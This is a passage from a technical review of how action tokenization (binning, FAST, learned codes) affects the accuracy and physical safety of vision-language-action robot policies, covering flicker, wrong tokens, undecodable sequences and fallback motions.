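Drift matters much less when the policy can detect and correct it. Plain rounding with 16 codewords per coordinate lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only one to four percentage points on three versions of LIBERO, where the policy regularly received new images. The loss was far larger in the replays, where nothing corrected the path.

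All of these policies produce continuous outputs, which the software then rounds. A policy that predicts tokens has no unrounded command to compute a remainder from, so it cannot apply error feedback while it runs. Instead, it has to learn from demonstrations that the encoder has already corrected. Liu and colleagues tried this with a small token-predicting policy. Its average success rate rose from 1.3% to 7.3%, but the whole gain came from one of three training runs. We therefore don't yet know whether error feedback helps a tokenized VLA, although the ActionCodec2 experiments show that a VLA can learn from labels of this kind.

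### Flicker between two bins

Shaking can start when the intended value lies near the boundary between two bins. A tiny change in the prediction then moves the command by a full bin, and the next change may move it back. The effect on the arm depends mostly on what the bins represent.

Let *w* be the bin width and *f* the control rate. If the bins represent velocities, a change of one bin alters the velocity by *w* within 1/*f* seconds, which is an acceleration of *wf*. If they represent positions, a change of one bin makes an arm at rest cover the distance *w* in 1/*f* seconds, so its average speed jumps from zero to *wf* and the acceleration is *wf*². The table gives the results for a joint with 256 bins at 50 Hz, and for a hand half a metre from that joint.

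| Command | Range | Bin width | Acceleration of the joint | Acceleration of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | −1 to 1 rad/s | 0.0078 rad/s | 0.4 rad/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| Absolute joint angle | 5.8 rad | 0.023 rad | 57 rad/s² | 28 m/s² |

The FR3's acceleration limit for the hand, quoted in the first section, is 9.0 m/s². Flickering velocities require about 2% of that, while a single step between neighbouring angle bins requires three times the limit. If the target jumps back at the next step, the acceleration doubles. Anyone standing nearby would notice the hand's target moving by 11 mm each time.

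The figure for absolute angles is close to a worst case, because few tasks use a joint's whole range and quantile normalization narrows the bins to match the range used. If the joint moves within a 1 rad range, a one-bin step gives about 10 rad/s², or 5 m/s² at the hand. The calculation also assumes that the arm reaches each raw target in time. A controller that spreads the 0.023 rad over a tenth of a second can make the move with about 9 rad/s². It would also average out most of a rapid flicker, but it would delay intended movements too. A controller that joins the targets with straight lines increases the acceleration, because the speed then changes by 1.1 rad/s within a millisecond.

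Binned deltas behave like velocities, so a change of one bin alters the plug robot's speed, though by only 2 mm/s. If the targets are joined by straight lines, that change produces a jerk of about 2,000 m/s³. A change of three bins would therefore exceed Franka's limit of 4,500 m/s³ and stop the arm, even though the movement would be hard to see.

Absolute commands therefore cannot drift, but flicker between their wide bins shakes the arm violently. Deltas reduce this shaking, though their errors add up. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* mentions that delta actions are small enough to tokenize well, and their small size is also why their flicker is gentle. Relative commands lie in between: the plug robot would need bins about 2 mm wide to cover one second of travel, and at 50 Hz a change of one bin would cause an acceleration of about 5 m/s².

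### Why FAST is smooth within a chunk

FAST has no bins for individual time steps, so this kind of flicker cannot occur in the same form. Pertsch and colleagues encode waves that span the whole chunk, so when one integer flips, all the steps change together. If the integer for *C*₀ flips from 2 to 3, all ten steps of the plug robot's chunk grow by 0.8 mm. The plug travels too far, but its speed changes no more abruptly than before.

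Most high-frequency coefficients round to zero, but the decoded motion can still shake if the policy predicts a nonzero one. Changing the highest coefficient of the plug robot's chunk from 0 to 1 makes neighbouring steps differ by up to 2.2 mm. The motion can also jump between one FAST chunk and the next, as in any chunked policy.

In the slow example chunk, FAST's average jerk, computed from successive displacements, is 10% above the demonstration's, while the binned version's is 2% below. FAST becomes the smoother of the two at higher control rates. At 50 Hz the demonstrated motion still has an average jerk of about 0.75 m/s³, but a change of one bin in a single step now adds about 5 m/s³, while FAST still describes the motion with a few slow waves. Both jerk figures are far below Franka's limit, so for delta commands the difference affects wear and comfort more than safety.

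The smoothing also removes sharp movements that the demonstrator intended. On the robot with symmetric percentiles of −25 and +25 mm, a single forward tap of 2.5 mm in an otherwise motionless chunk produces no scaled coefficient above 0.45, so all ten round to zero and the tap disappears. A short corrective pull away from a surface would disappear in the same way.

### Measured smoothness

There is very little direct evidence on how much robots shake under different encodings. An ideal experiment would run the same policy on the same arm with bins, FAST and a flow head, and record the arm's acceleration and jerk. None of the studies discussed here does this.

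Yi and colleagues come closest. They trained otherwise matched discrete and continuous heads and compared the jerk in predicted chunks with the jerk in the recorded ones. For the hand positions *pₕ* in a chunk, they average the size of

*pₕ*₊₃ − 3*pₕ*₊₂ + 3*pₕ*₊₁ − *pₕ*

over all steps and divide by the same average for the demonstration. A ratio of 1 means that the prediction is as abrupt as the demonstrator, and a lower ratio means that the policy has smoothed the motion. Continuous regression scored well below 1 on every dataset. The researchers argue that discrete heads succeed partly because they allow more variation within a chunk.

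So discrete heads seem to produce less smooth chunks, but this may not be a defect, because some abrupt changes are necessary, for example when the gripper reaches an object and has to stop. The ratio does not show whether a change is of this kind or is flicker between bins, and it measures predictions rather than the motion of an arm.

*SmoothVLA* (2026) reports the jerk of the simulated hand under OpenVLA, a discrete policy that uses bins. Jerk averaged 0.374 m/s³ over four LIBERO suites after ordinary training and 0.402 m/s³ after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The training method can therefore affect smoothness even when the encoding stays the same. Both averages are roughly one ten-thousandth of Franka's limit, but an average over a whole episode can hide short peaks, and the limit applies to commands one millisecond apart.

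Other papers offer weaker evidence that tokens make motion rough. *ViPRA* (2025) plots the outputs of discrete and continuous policies and relates their smoothness to quantization, training loss and control space. Because the plots reflect all three, they cannot isolate the effect of the encoding. *LabVLA* (2026) switches from FAST tokens to a flow head on the grounds that the tokens lose the smoothness laboratory work requires. That may be true of its policy's predictions, but it does not follow from FAST's decoder, which favours smooth curves.

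Flow heads can also produce jerky actions. *ACG* (2025) introduces a method to make the actions within a flow policy's chunk more coherent, and tests it by measuring jerk at the motors. Simply smoothing the actions reduced their variation but often made them inaccurate.

Simulated success rates are unlikely to reveal a shaking arm. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that a simulated controller absorbs jitter that a real arm would execute. The paper studies rounding a network's weights rather than its actions, but its test would also suit action encodings. The researchers computed the jerk of the commanded arm positions and the jump in velocity between chunks, and compared both with the original model's. On three benchmarks, the rounded network's motion was slightly smoother than the original's. On a fourth, where its success rate also fell, its jerk was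 1.9 times the original's.

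## Wrong tokens near bin edges and outside the training data

Policies often predict a different token from the one that encodes the demonstrated action. The previous two sections assumed they don't, which left rounding as the only error. How much a wrong token matters depends on what it decodes to.

### Two demonstrations on either side of an edge

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, call the distance from an action to the nearest boundary between tokens its token margin. One of the plug robot's bin boundaries lies at 11.96 mm. If one demonstrator advances 11.95 mm and another 11.97 mm in the same scene, the encoder labels these steps 163 and 164. The policy receives the same images with two labels, so at best it can give each token a probability of one half.

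A small margin therefore leaves some training loss that no policy can remove. Suppose that demonstrations of the same step vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. The formula that Chen and colleagues derive for a single boundary then gives these values:

| Average displacement | Token margin | Demonstrations labelled with the neighbouring token | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 0.039 mm | 2.5% | 0.12 |
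| 1 mm | 0.020 mm | 16% | 0.45 |
| 0 mm | 0 mm | 50% | 0.69 |

*ActionCodec* (2026) defines a similar measure for any tokenizer. It adds Gaussian noise to each action, encodes the result and averages the entropy, or unpredictability, of the tokens.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the policy gives to the labelled token. If the label is token 164 and the policy gives it 10%, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.3, whether the other 90% is on token 165 (a 12.3 mm advance) or token 1 (a 19.9 mm retreat).

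This is probably less harmful for bins than it sounds. Labels near an edge fall on both sides of it, so the policy can learn that neighbouring tokens belong to similar scenes. Developers can also make the labels reflect the distance between bins. In their RoboCasa experiments, Yi and colleagues gave each neighbouring bin about 4.5% of the labelled bin's weight, but used ordinary labels on another benchmark, Push-T.

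*Discrete-WAM* (2026), whose policy predicts accelerations, splits each label between the nearest bin centres in proportion to how close it is to each. For a 12 mm step of the plug robot, this would put 70% on token 164 and 30% on token 163, whose centres have a weighted average of exactly 12 mm. The labels then change gradually across a bin edge. But decoding by averaging can make the robot steer between two good paths instead of following one, which is also a problem with regression.

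*E0* (2025) defends penalizing every wrong bin equally, arguing that this strictness forces the network to learn exact, fine detail. The paper argues that regression smooths the motion too much because it barely penalizes near misses.

### How far one wrong token reaches

A bin token sets one coordinate at one time step, so a wrong token changes only that step's command. If the policy picks the bin next to the correct one, the plug robot's step is off by 0.2 mm, or by 3.1 mm with 16 bins. With delta commands, the positions in the rest of the chunk shift by the same amount. The policy can also pick a distant bin, which can make a step on this robot wrong by up to 50 mm.

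In FAST, one wrong token can change every step. The integers for the example chunk were 3, 6, −1, −1 and then zeros. If the policy predicts 4 instead of 3, the plug travels 7.9 mm too far. If it predicts 5 instead of 6, the first and last steps each change by 1.1 mm in opposite directions.

Now suppose it predicts −6 instead of 6. The plug still travels 73.7 mm, but it starts with a retreat of 1.3 mm and ends with a step of 13.9 mm, so it hits the socket at 139 mm/s instead of the demonstrated 10 mm/s. A trained policy should rarely confuse 6 with −6, but cross-entropy penalizes this mistake no more than the harmless confusion of 6 with 5. (FAST tokens can also stand for several integers, so a wrong one may leave a sequence that doesn't decode at all.)

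The effect of a wrong learned code depends on the decoder, which usually reads all the codes together. In QinCo, one of the quantizers that Chen and colleagues tested, a network generates each list of codes from the codes already chosen. The same token can therefore stand for different vectors depending on the tokens before it, so an early mistake changes the meaning of every later token.

### Matches, benign mismatches and uncontrolled mismatches

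Chen and colleagues divide a tokenized policy's predictions into three types:

- **Match:** the policy predicts exactly the tokens that encode the demonstrated chunk. The only error left is the tokenizer's reconstruction error.
- **Benign mismatch:** the predicted tokens encode another demonstrated chunk that would also have been acceptable in the same scene. The error is at most the distance between the two chunks plus the reconstruction error of the second.
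- **Uncontrolled mismatch:** the policy predicts anything else. The resulting motion may still be fine, but neither stage of training limits how bad it can be.

For the expected error *J* of a predicted chunk, they prove

*J* ≤ *L*_tok + *c* · *L*_AR · *M*.

Here *L*_tok is the average reconstruction error, *L*_AR is the policy's cross-entropy loss, and *M* is the average error of the decoded motion when the tokens don't match. The constant *c* is 1 if the policy samples its tokens and 1.44 if it always takes the most likely one. Training the tokenizer reduces *L*_tok, and training the policy reduces *L*_AR, which makes mismatches rarer, but neither is designed to reduce *M*.

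A thought experiment in the paper shows why. Suppose we add a large displacement *R* to a trained decoder's output for every token sequence that encodes no training chunk. The tokenizer's loss doesn't change, because training never decodes those sequences. The policy's loss doesn't change either, because it compares tokens without decoding them. But whenever the policy predicts one of those sequences, the robot's motion is wrong by about *R*, which can be arbitrarily large.

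Even a benign mismatch isn't fully under the tokenizer's control, since its error depends on how similar the demonstrations are.

The argument doesn't apply to binning or clipped outputs, which are bounded. But on the plug robot, that bound still allows an error of 50 mm in one step, which is enough to hit something.

### Accurate tokenizers with poor policies

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on 22 learned tokenizers, which combined three encoder-decoder designs with five kinds of quantizer. Each tokenizer turned 8 time steps into 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. The researchers trained the same small autoregressive policy with each tokenizer on three simulated benchmarks: Robomimic, LIBERO and RoboTwin, which includes two-armed tasks.

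In a first test of how much error a task tolerates, adding a little random noise to the commands of a flow-matching policy made little difference. With large amounts of noise, success on three Robomimic tasks fell from 97% to 17%, from 100% to 64% and from 79% to 3%. A tokenizer with a large reconstruction error can therefore make a policy fail even if the policy predicts the tokens correctly.

Below that level, more accurate reconstruction no longer predicted a higher success rate. Among the residual tokenizers, policies whose tokenizers had larger reconstruction errors tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.50 on the three tasks. Ordinary binning with 256 bins reconstructed actions about ten times more accurately than the learned tokenizers, but its policy succeeded in 67.7% of Robomimic trials, close to the learned tokenizers' average of 65.4%.

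Another experiment separates the effect of rounding from that of wrong predictions. The researchers took action chunks from the flow policy, encoded and decoded them, and had the simulated robot execute the result, so no policy had to predict tokens. Across 63 tokenizers, success on each task was high and varied fairly little. When policies had to predict the tokens themselves, success varied widely and was nearly always lower. Most of the difference between these tokenizers therefore comes from predicting the tokens rather than from rounding.

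### Sequences that never occurred in training

Apart from two cases in which the tokenizer had collapsed to only two sequences, at most 3.8% of the policies' most likely predictions on held-out Robomimic data exactly matched the encoded demonstration. While the simulated robots ran, the policies also often predicted sequences whose beginning, or prefix, never appeared among the encoded training chunks. This happened with every kind of quantizer.

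A new combination of tokens often encodes the right motion for a new situation, and the nearest familiar combination may encode the right motion for a different one. To test whether new combinations are dangerous, Chen and colleagues allowed the policy to choose only tokens that continued a sequence from the training data. Success fell by 15 to 20 percentage points on average on the three tasks, and the error of the decoded actions rose in 64 of 66 cases. The other two cases were the collapsed tokenizers, for which the restriction changed nothing.

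Binning is the clearest example. In a variant where the policy predicted only the first eight bin tokens of each chunk, 10 of 116,977 predictions during trials occurred in the training data. A safety monitor that flagged every unfamiliar token sequence would therefore raise an alarm at almost every prediction.

### Training the tokenizer for the policy's mistakes

The remedy in *Beyond Reconstruction* is called ProAct, and it changes only how the tokenizer trains. Its first part, token balance regularization, aims to enlarge the margins. An encoder may respond to directions in which actions vary only by noise. If *w* is its response to useful variation and *u* its response to noise, both as vectors at right angles, the margin shrinks by a factor of

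√(1 + ‖*u*‖²/‖*w*‖²).

An encoder that responds equally to both therefore loses 29% of its margin without gaining any information. ProAct rescales the training updates so that the encoder unlearns its response to noise faster. The proof covers a simple linear encoder, but the policies' loss also fell by 10% to 12% with real tokenizers, while reconstruction error rose by 7%.

The second part, token perturbation, targets *M*. Training replaces some tokens with nearby codes and still requires the decoder to reconstruct the original chunk. When the researchers sampled many predictions for the same scene, the worst of the mismatched ones decoded to smaller errors than without this training. This is the paper's closest result to a safety measure, because the worst sample matters more than the average to a person standing next to a robot.

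| Test | Ordinary training | ProAct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated benchmarks, 8 steps executed per chunk | – | – | 11.3 |
| Small VLA on LIBERO, 8 tokenizers | 26.2% | 48.1% | 21.8 |
| Real UR5 arm, two tasks, 5 tokenizers | 18.7% | 55.3% | 36.7 |

The average gain on the simulated benchmarks leaves out two tokenizers that scored 0% with ordinary training and would have inflated it. QinCo, in which early mistakes spread furthest, gained 22.6 points. But the gains aren't universal. When the robot executed four steps per chunk on RoboTwin, one tokenizer dropped from 48% to 23%. Chen and colleagues trained each tokenizer only once and lacked the computing power to train the VLAs to convergence, so the average is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

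### Putting similar motions close together

If similar tokens stood for similar motions, predicting a token close to the correct one would do little harm. Binning already orders tokens this way, and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to give learned codes the same order in *ActionPiece*.

The method defines a physical distance between chunks that combines differences in position, rotation and gripper state. During tokenizer training, it picks a near chunk and a far chunk for each example, at the 5th and 95th percentiles of distance within the batch. One extra loss term trains the tokenizer to give the near chunk an internal representation more similar to the example's than the far chunk's is. Another applies the same rule to the probabilities with which the quantizer assigns codes.

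To check the result, the researchers rank each chunk's 32 nearest neighbours by distance, then encode and decode the chunks and rank the neighbours again. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.902 with a standard residual tokenizer and 0.953 with ActionPiece. Policy success rose from 90.9% to 94.8% on LIBERO, and from 60.4% to 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus, which tests policies under changes such as camera position and lighting without further training. Across 55 evaluations, success correlated more strongly with this ranking measure (0.68) than with reconstruction accuracy (0.54).

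The ranking measure compares correctly encoded chunks, however, and not the outcome of wrong tokens. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, test wrong tokens directly. Their method leaves the tokenizer alone and changes how the policy scores its options. An ordinary policy learns a separate score for each token from scratch, as if the tokens were unrelated. With CAP, the network outputs a point *u*, and token *k* gets the score

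−τ‖*u* − *V*ₖ‖²,

where *V*ₖ is the tokenizer's own vector for that code and τ is a learned scale. Tokens with similar vectors therefore get similar scores.

CAP hardly changed how often the policy chose the right token, which was between about 20% and 40% of the time. The researchers also forced the policy to choose wrong tokens and measured the decoded motion. For six of the eight tokenizers, this motion was closer to the demonstration with CAP than without it, and for the other two CAP made little difference. On a real robot, CAP raised the average success rate over four tokenizers and two tasks from 22% to 57%.

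Shuffling which vector belonged to which token cut success far below the ordinary policy's, so the order matters. The researchers also trained the ordinary policy with softened labels, which gave more weight to wrong tokens that decode to nearly the right motion. It did better than a policy trained with the strict labels that *E0* recommends, but worse than CAP. Strict labels may still suit bins, where the decoder does not have to learn which tokens are neighbours.

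### Does the error stay bounded over a long run?

A small mistake moves the robot to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it may make a larger one. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out when this process stays under control. They consider a policy that imitates *n* demonstrations for *H* steps and can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. With a rounding error of ε and |Π| candidate policies to choose from, the reward it loses compared with the demonstrator is at most of the order

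*H*√(log|Π|/*n*) + *H*²ε.

More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, which grows with the square of the run length. This is undesirable but much better than exponential growth.

This result requires the physical system to be stable, so that the effect of a wrong action fades exponentially. It also requires the policy to be smooth, meaning that a slightly different state changes its choice of tokens only slightly. Cao and Xie warn that without enough stability, the error can grow without bound.

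Delta commands don't meet the stability condition, because their errors persist until something corrects them. The paper's more general theorem still covers them, but applying it gives a rounding term that grows with *H*³. Absolute commands, whose errors don't persist, fit the theory better.

Learned codes can violate the smoothness condition. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth demonstrator and a learned quantizer whose average error is tiny. The policy still loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, even with unlimited data. The average error covers only states that the demonstrator visited, and rounding pushes the robot slightly off that path. There, the code for a nearly identical action may decode to a very different one.

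This can't happen with binning. Rounding moves each action by at most ε, so two actions *d* apart decode to values at most *d* + 2ε apart. The two demonstrations at the start of this section are 0.02 mm apart, so their decoded values are at most 0.22 mm apart. Cao and Xie describe FAST as binning in frequency space, and its rounding error is also bounded for every chunk in the normal range. But that bound limits the error in the decoded actions only when the policy predicts the right tokens, not when it predicts −6 instead of 6.

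They also propose a remedy that doesn't need a smooth policy. The software learns a model of the system, runs the policy inside that model, and has the robot copy the resulting actions. The rounding term then grows only in proportion to *H*. But the robot no longer looks at its surroundings while it moves, so it would not react to a hand in its way. (The authors suggest limiting this to short stretches.)

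These results assume that the reward changes gradually with the robot's state and actions, so they also don't provide bounds on collisions. A plug that moves one millimetre further may go from touching nothing to cracking a screen.

### Has a bin edge ever hurt anything?

"Distribution shift at bin edges" combines two worries. The first is that a tiny difference in an action can change its token, which is true of every discrete encoding. With 255 bins, this change moves the plug robot by 0.2 mm, less than its controller's error, so it seems unlikely to be dangerous by itself. Coarse bins or absolute commands make the step larger, but then the danger comes from the width of the bins.

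The second worry is that an unfamiliar scene leads to a badly wrong token. For learned codes, there is good evidence that wrong tokens cause tasks to fail, since ProAct and CAP both raise success by a lot. None of these studies traces a collision or excessive force to a wrong token, so the link to safety failures is inferred from task results. The inference is plausible, especially for codes in which one token shapes the whole chunk. But continuous heads can also go wrong in unfamiliar scenes, and none of these studies compares how badly each type fails.

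The nearest thing to safety data comes from Lian and colleagues, who tested ActionPiece on VLA-Arena, a simulated benchmark that reports a cumulative safety cost alongside success. These are the results at the middle of its three difficulty levels, compared with the flow-based π0.5:

| Task | Model | Success | Safety cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | ActionPiece | 76% | 21.2 |
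| Moving obstacles | π0.5 | 44% | 8.8 |
| Avoiding hazards | ActionPiece | 22% | 4.0 |
| Avoiding hazards | π0.5 | 30% | 15.0 |

In both tasks, the model that succeeded more often also had the higher safety cost. The two models differ in much more than their action encoding, so the table doesn't show which encoding is safer. But the results suggest that higher success rates are poor evidence that ProAct, CAP or ActionPiece makes a robot safer for people nearby, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating their gains as safety guarantees.

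## Token sequences that decode to no valid action

A wrong FAST token can leave the robot with no motion to execute, whereas a wrong bin token changes one step of the motion. Each FAST token expands into a varying number of integers, one or more, but the decoder needs exactly one integer for every time step and action dimension to reverse the frequency transform. The policy chooses tokens by probability, and nothing in the algorithm ensures that they expand into the required number of integers.

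The plug robot's chunk has ten steps and one dimension, so it needs ten integers. The tokens 3, 6, (−1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) supply 1 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 10 integers. If the policy ends with a token for eight zeros instead of six, the total is 12, decoding fails and the robot loses the whole chunk, even though the two extra zeros carry no information about the motion.

In *Action Decoding Errors*, a developer posting as kiddyna reported that a policy trained on part of LIBERO generated 12 tokens that expanded to only 33 integers. The policy needed 35 because its action chunks had five steps and seven dimensions.

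### One zero too many

In *OAT*, Liu and colleagues warn that repairing such a sequence by cutting off the surplus or filling the gap with zeros can be catastrophic, because one extra or missing integer shifts all the integers after it into the wrong places.

Suppose the plug robot can also move sideways, with percentiles of −25 and +25 mm, and the demonstration goes straight ahead. FAST interleaves the two axes, so the chunk becomes 20 integers,

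3, 0, 6, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0, …, 0,

in which every second integer belongs to the sideways axis. Now the policy generates one zero too many after the 3:

3, 0, 0, 6, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, …, 0.

That makes 21 integers. If the software drops the last one, the 6 and both −1s end up on the sideways axis, and the forward axis keeps only the 3. The plug then advances by a steady 7.4 mm per step and reaches the socket at 74 mm/s instead of slowing down. On the way it swings 23 mm to one side and back.

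The damage depends on where in the sequence the extra or missing integers fall. If the extra zero had come at the end, dropping it would have restored the intended motion exactly. In kiddyna's example, if the two missing integers belonged near the start, a value meant for the gripper would rotate the hand instead.

The decoder also can't detect a shift if a second mistake cancels the first. Suppose the policy inserts the early zero but omits one at the end. The total is still the required 20, so the decoder returns the swinging motion without raising an error.

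### Failure rates from 1% to 88%

Three studies measured how often policies generate undecodable sequences. In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on about 90 demonstrations of an arm stacking buckets and tested it on 300 moments from held-out demonstrations. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) ran π0-FAST, the token version of π0, on the simulated benchmark VLA-Arena, in an audit mainly about a defect in the benchmark's safety score. Li and colleagues decoded the FAST tokens that SHAPE's backbone learns to predict, although the robot moves with a flow head.

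| Policy | Test | Undecodable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket stacking | tokens sampled at random | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Bucket stacking | most likely tokens | 251 of 300 (84%) |
| π0-FAST, LoRA fine-tuning | VLA-Arena, main runs | 78,605 of 168,000 (47%) |
| π0-FAST, full fine-tuning | VLA-Arena, ten episodes | 2 of 202 (1%) |
| SHAPE | robot recordings | 15% |
| SHAPE | human recordings | 16% |
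| SHAPE without human training data | human recordings | 799 of 800 |

When Zhan and colleagues used the tokenizer to encode the demonstrated action chunks for the same 300 moments, every sequence decoded. The failures arise only when a policy generates the tokens.

Jiang's comparison shows how much depends on the particular checkpoint, or set of trained weights. Both π0-FAST checkpoints came from the same release, and both ran through the same software on the same type of GPU. One used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the direct comparison, this checkpoint failed to decode 262 of 600 sequences and completed none of its ten episodes. The fully fine-tuned checkpoint completed all ten. (Each had only five distinct episodes, because the policy always took the most likely token and the two trials of each task came out identical.)

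This rules out the shared tokenizer and decoder as the cause. Jiang can't tell whether the fault lies in the LoRA weights or in the configuration released with them, because the two checkpoints also used different training settings. FAST makes the failure possible, but how often it happens depends on the checkpoint, so neither 1% nor 88% is a failure rate for FAST in general.

Small differences between policies can produce such a wide spread because a single miscount ruins the whole chunk. If each of 30 tokens independently had a 2% chance of causing a miscount, 45% of chunks would fail. For only 1% of chunks to fail, the chance per token would have to be about 1 in 3,000.

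Real tokens are not independent, and a policy can learn to keep count. Given the correct preceding tokens, SHAPE predicts the labelled next token only 45% of the time on robot recordings, yet 85% of the sequences it generates for those recordings decode. More training also seems to help. Between 30,000 and 40,000 steps, SHAPE's decoding failure rate fell from 19% to 15% on robot recordings and from 26% to 16% on human ones.

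The last row of the table is the most worrying for safety because it shows that a low failure rate in familiar scenes doesn't guarantee a low one elsewhere. The version of SHAPE that never trained on human recordings decoded 82% of its sequences on robot data but only one of 800 on human data. Switching from robots to people is an extreme change, and moving to a new kitchen would presumably cause fewer decoding failures.

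The effect of these failures on task success is less clear. The LoRA checkpoint succeeded in none of 2,800 episodes in Jiang's main runs. About 28 of the 60 chunks it generated per episode failed to decode, so it spent nearly half of each episode on the decoder's fallback motion, but the chunks that did decode may also have been poor. In the bucket task, FAST succeeded in none of 20 real trials, but neither did binning or a diffusion policy, which can't have decoding failures. The fully fine-tuned π0-FAST completed its episodes despite two failed chunks, so an occasional failure doesn't necessarily ruin a task.

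Even at a 1% rate, failures are frequent for a robot that works all day. If the plug robot generates one chunk per second, about 36 chunks an hour will not decode to a valid action.

### Zero is not always standing still

When decoding fails, the released code, *processing action tokenizer*, prints an error message and replaces every coefficient with zero, which the inverse transform turns into a chunk of zeros. In the openpi software that runs π0-FAST, *tokenizer.py* returns this chunk in the same form as any other. Unless a developer adds a separate check, the rest of the system receives no signal that decoding failed.

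These zeros are in normalized units, where zero means the midpoint between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. What that midpoint does to the robot depends on the type of command:

| Commands | Percentiles | Midpoint | Motion of the plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | −20 and +30 mm per step | +5 mm per step | advances 50 mm over the chunk |
| Relative | −200 and +300 mm | +50 mm | jumps 50 mm forward in the first step, then waits |
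| Absolute | 0 and 400 mm from the base | 200 mm | goes to 200 mm from wherever it was |

With delta commands, the plug moves forward at 50 mm/s even though the policy has produced no usable action. If the plug is already touching the faceplate beside the socket, the force can reach 100 N by the end of the chunk, as in the first section.

With absolute commands, the fallback moves the arm toward the middle of its range. If the plug is in a socket at 380 mm, the fallback pulls it back 180 mm in a single step. Covering that distance from rest in a tenth of a second requires an acceleration of at least 36 m/s², four times Franka's limit for the FR3, so the arm would probably stop with an error unless the controller smoothed the move. The fallback also sends the gripper to its midpoint, so the robot might loosen its grip on whatever it is carrying.

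Dong and colleagues write that the policy emits a "stationary rest action" in this fallback, whereas Jiang found that the zeros became a fixed action that made the robot drift. Both can be right, because a chunk of zeros is stationary if the commands are displacements or velocities and their percentiles are symmetric around zero, but not necessarily otherwise. The plug robot with percentiles of −25 and +25 mm would stand still, but the one with −20 and +30 mm would move forward. Demonstrators who reach forward faster than they pull back will produce asymmetric percentiles like these. A developer can check for this before deployment by converting an array of zeros into physical units.

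If the fallback stops the arm, the failure can repeat. A policy that always takes the most likely token will generate the same undecodable sequence until camera noise or a change in the scene alters the images it receives. A policy that samples tokens randomly may generate a valid sequence on the next attempt. If attempts were independent, a policy with a 47% failure rate would fail five times in a row about 2% of the time, and one with an 88% failure rate about half the time.

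### Freezes in the Pennsylvania trials

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 informal trials of π0-FAST-DROID in a kitchen at the University of Pennsylvania. The model controlled a Franka Panda arm using one side camera and one wrist camera. In a common failure, the arm froze mid-task until a person intervened.

GRASP Lab suggests three possible causes, and only one is an undecodable sequence. In that case, the logged array had 79 values, one short of ten complete steps of eight values each. According to GRASP Lab, the software then defaults to no motion, and the robot recovers quickly because it keeps querying the policy. "No motion" would be accurate if this robot's percentiles are roughly symmetric.

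The other two causes fit the long freezes better. The model may not understand an unfamiliar object or instruction. It also has no memory and may have learned to imitate pauses, as OpenVLA did. When told to open a drawer, the arm grasped the handle and stopped. According to GRASP Lab, most training images of a hand on a handle show nothing moving. Staff at Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, recommended sampling the tokens with some randomness. Randomness would also help a policy that keeps generating the same undecodable sequence, so an improvement would not show which problem had caused the freeze.

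GRASP Lab doesn't report how many freezes each cause produced, so the trials are weak evidence that decoding failures commonly stop a robot for long. When the researchers covered the wrist camera, however, the arm froze and never recovered. SHAPE's near-total failure on unfamiliar recordings suggests that undecodable sequences could be the cause, which checking the decoder's log would confirm or rule out.

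An arm that freezes after a decoding failure can start moving again without warning as soon as a later sequence decodes, so it isn't necessarily safe to reach in and help. GRASP Lab warns users not to shut down the inference server during a freeze and to be careful because the robot may continue moving.

The robot also sometimes hit or grasped people's hands in these trials. GRASP Lab attributes this to poor judgement of distance and the lack of safety constraints, not to decoding failures.

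### Stopping the arm

Liu and colleagues regard the decoding error as a necessary safety assertion, a check that halts a program before it acts on corrupted data. They argue that the robot should output a no-op rather than execute coefficients that may be in the wrong places. The swinging plug supports their argument. The released decoder discards the bad coefficients, as they recommend, but may then command a motion instead of a no-op.

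For the arm to stop properly, the decoder has to report the failure so that the controller can hold the arm at its measured position. With a spring-type controller, holding the measured position also releases the pressure on anything the arm is pushing against, because the target no longer lies behind the surface. If the controller held the previous target instead, the arm would keep pushing.

Stopping can cause damage too. If the plug is half inserted in the moving carriage from the earlier example, stopping for a single step bends its pins. For tasks like this, the controller needs a fallback motion that follows the carriage, and it can't derive that motion from the failed chunk.

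### Repairing the sequence

Dong and colleagues repair invalid sequences with a "soft decode" that pads short ones with zeros and truncates long ones. They reason that the important coefficients come early, so changes at the end have little effect. The soft decode improved FAST's task performance, and they used it for all the FAST results they report.

That is true if the count went wrong near the end, but if it went wrong near the start, Liu and colleagues' warning applies. Most of the integers are zeros that fall near the end, but byte-pair encoding packs these zeros into a few tokens, so a large share of the tokens describe the early, important coefficients. Neither group reports where the miscounts occur. The improvement in task performance suggests that a repaired chunk is usually more useful than a discarded one. Near a person, however, an occasional violent swing could matter more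 than the average benefit.

Repair doesn't recover lost time either. In a simulated test where the robot's clock kept running, Dong and colleagues measured how long the robot waited for its first action. The median was 0.9 seconds with FAST, but one request in ten took more than 4.1 seconds. With ActionCodec, a learned tokenizer, these figures were 0.57 and 0.60 seconds. Sequences that run on without ending would explain FAST's long delays, although the paper does not give a cause. Capping the number of tokens would limit the wait but might leave the sequence incomplete.

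### Allowing only valid lengths

The software can also prevent miscounts while the policy generates tokens. After the tokens for 3, 6 and (−1, −1), the plug robot's chunk needs six more integers. A mask could block any token that expands to more than six integers and keep the policy from stopping before the total reaches ten. As long as single integers have their own tokens, the policy can always complete the chunk.

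The mask has to track how many coefficients the tokens so far decode to. Li and colleagues restricted SHAPE to FAST tokens and the end marker, but 15% of its sequences on robot recordings still failed to decode.

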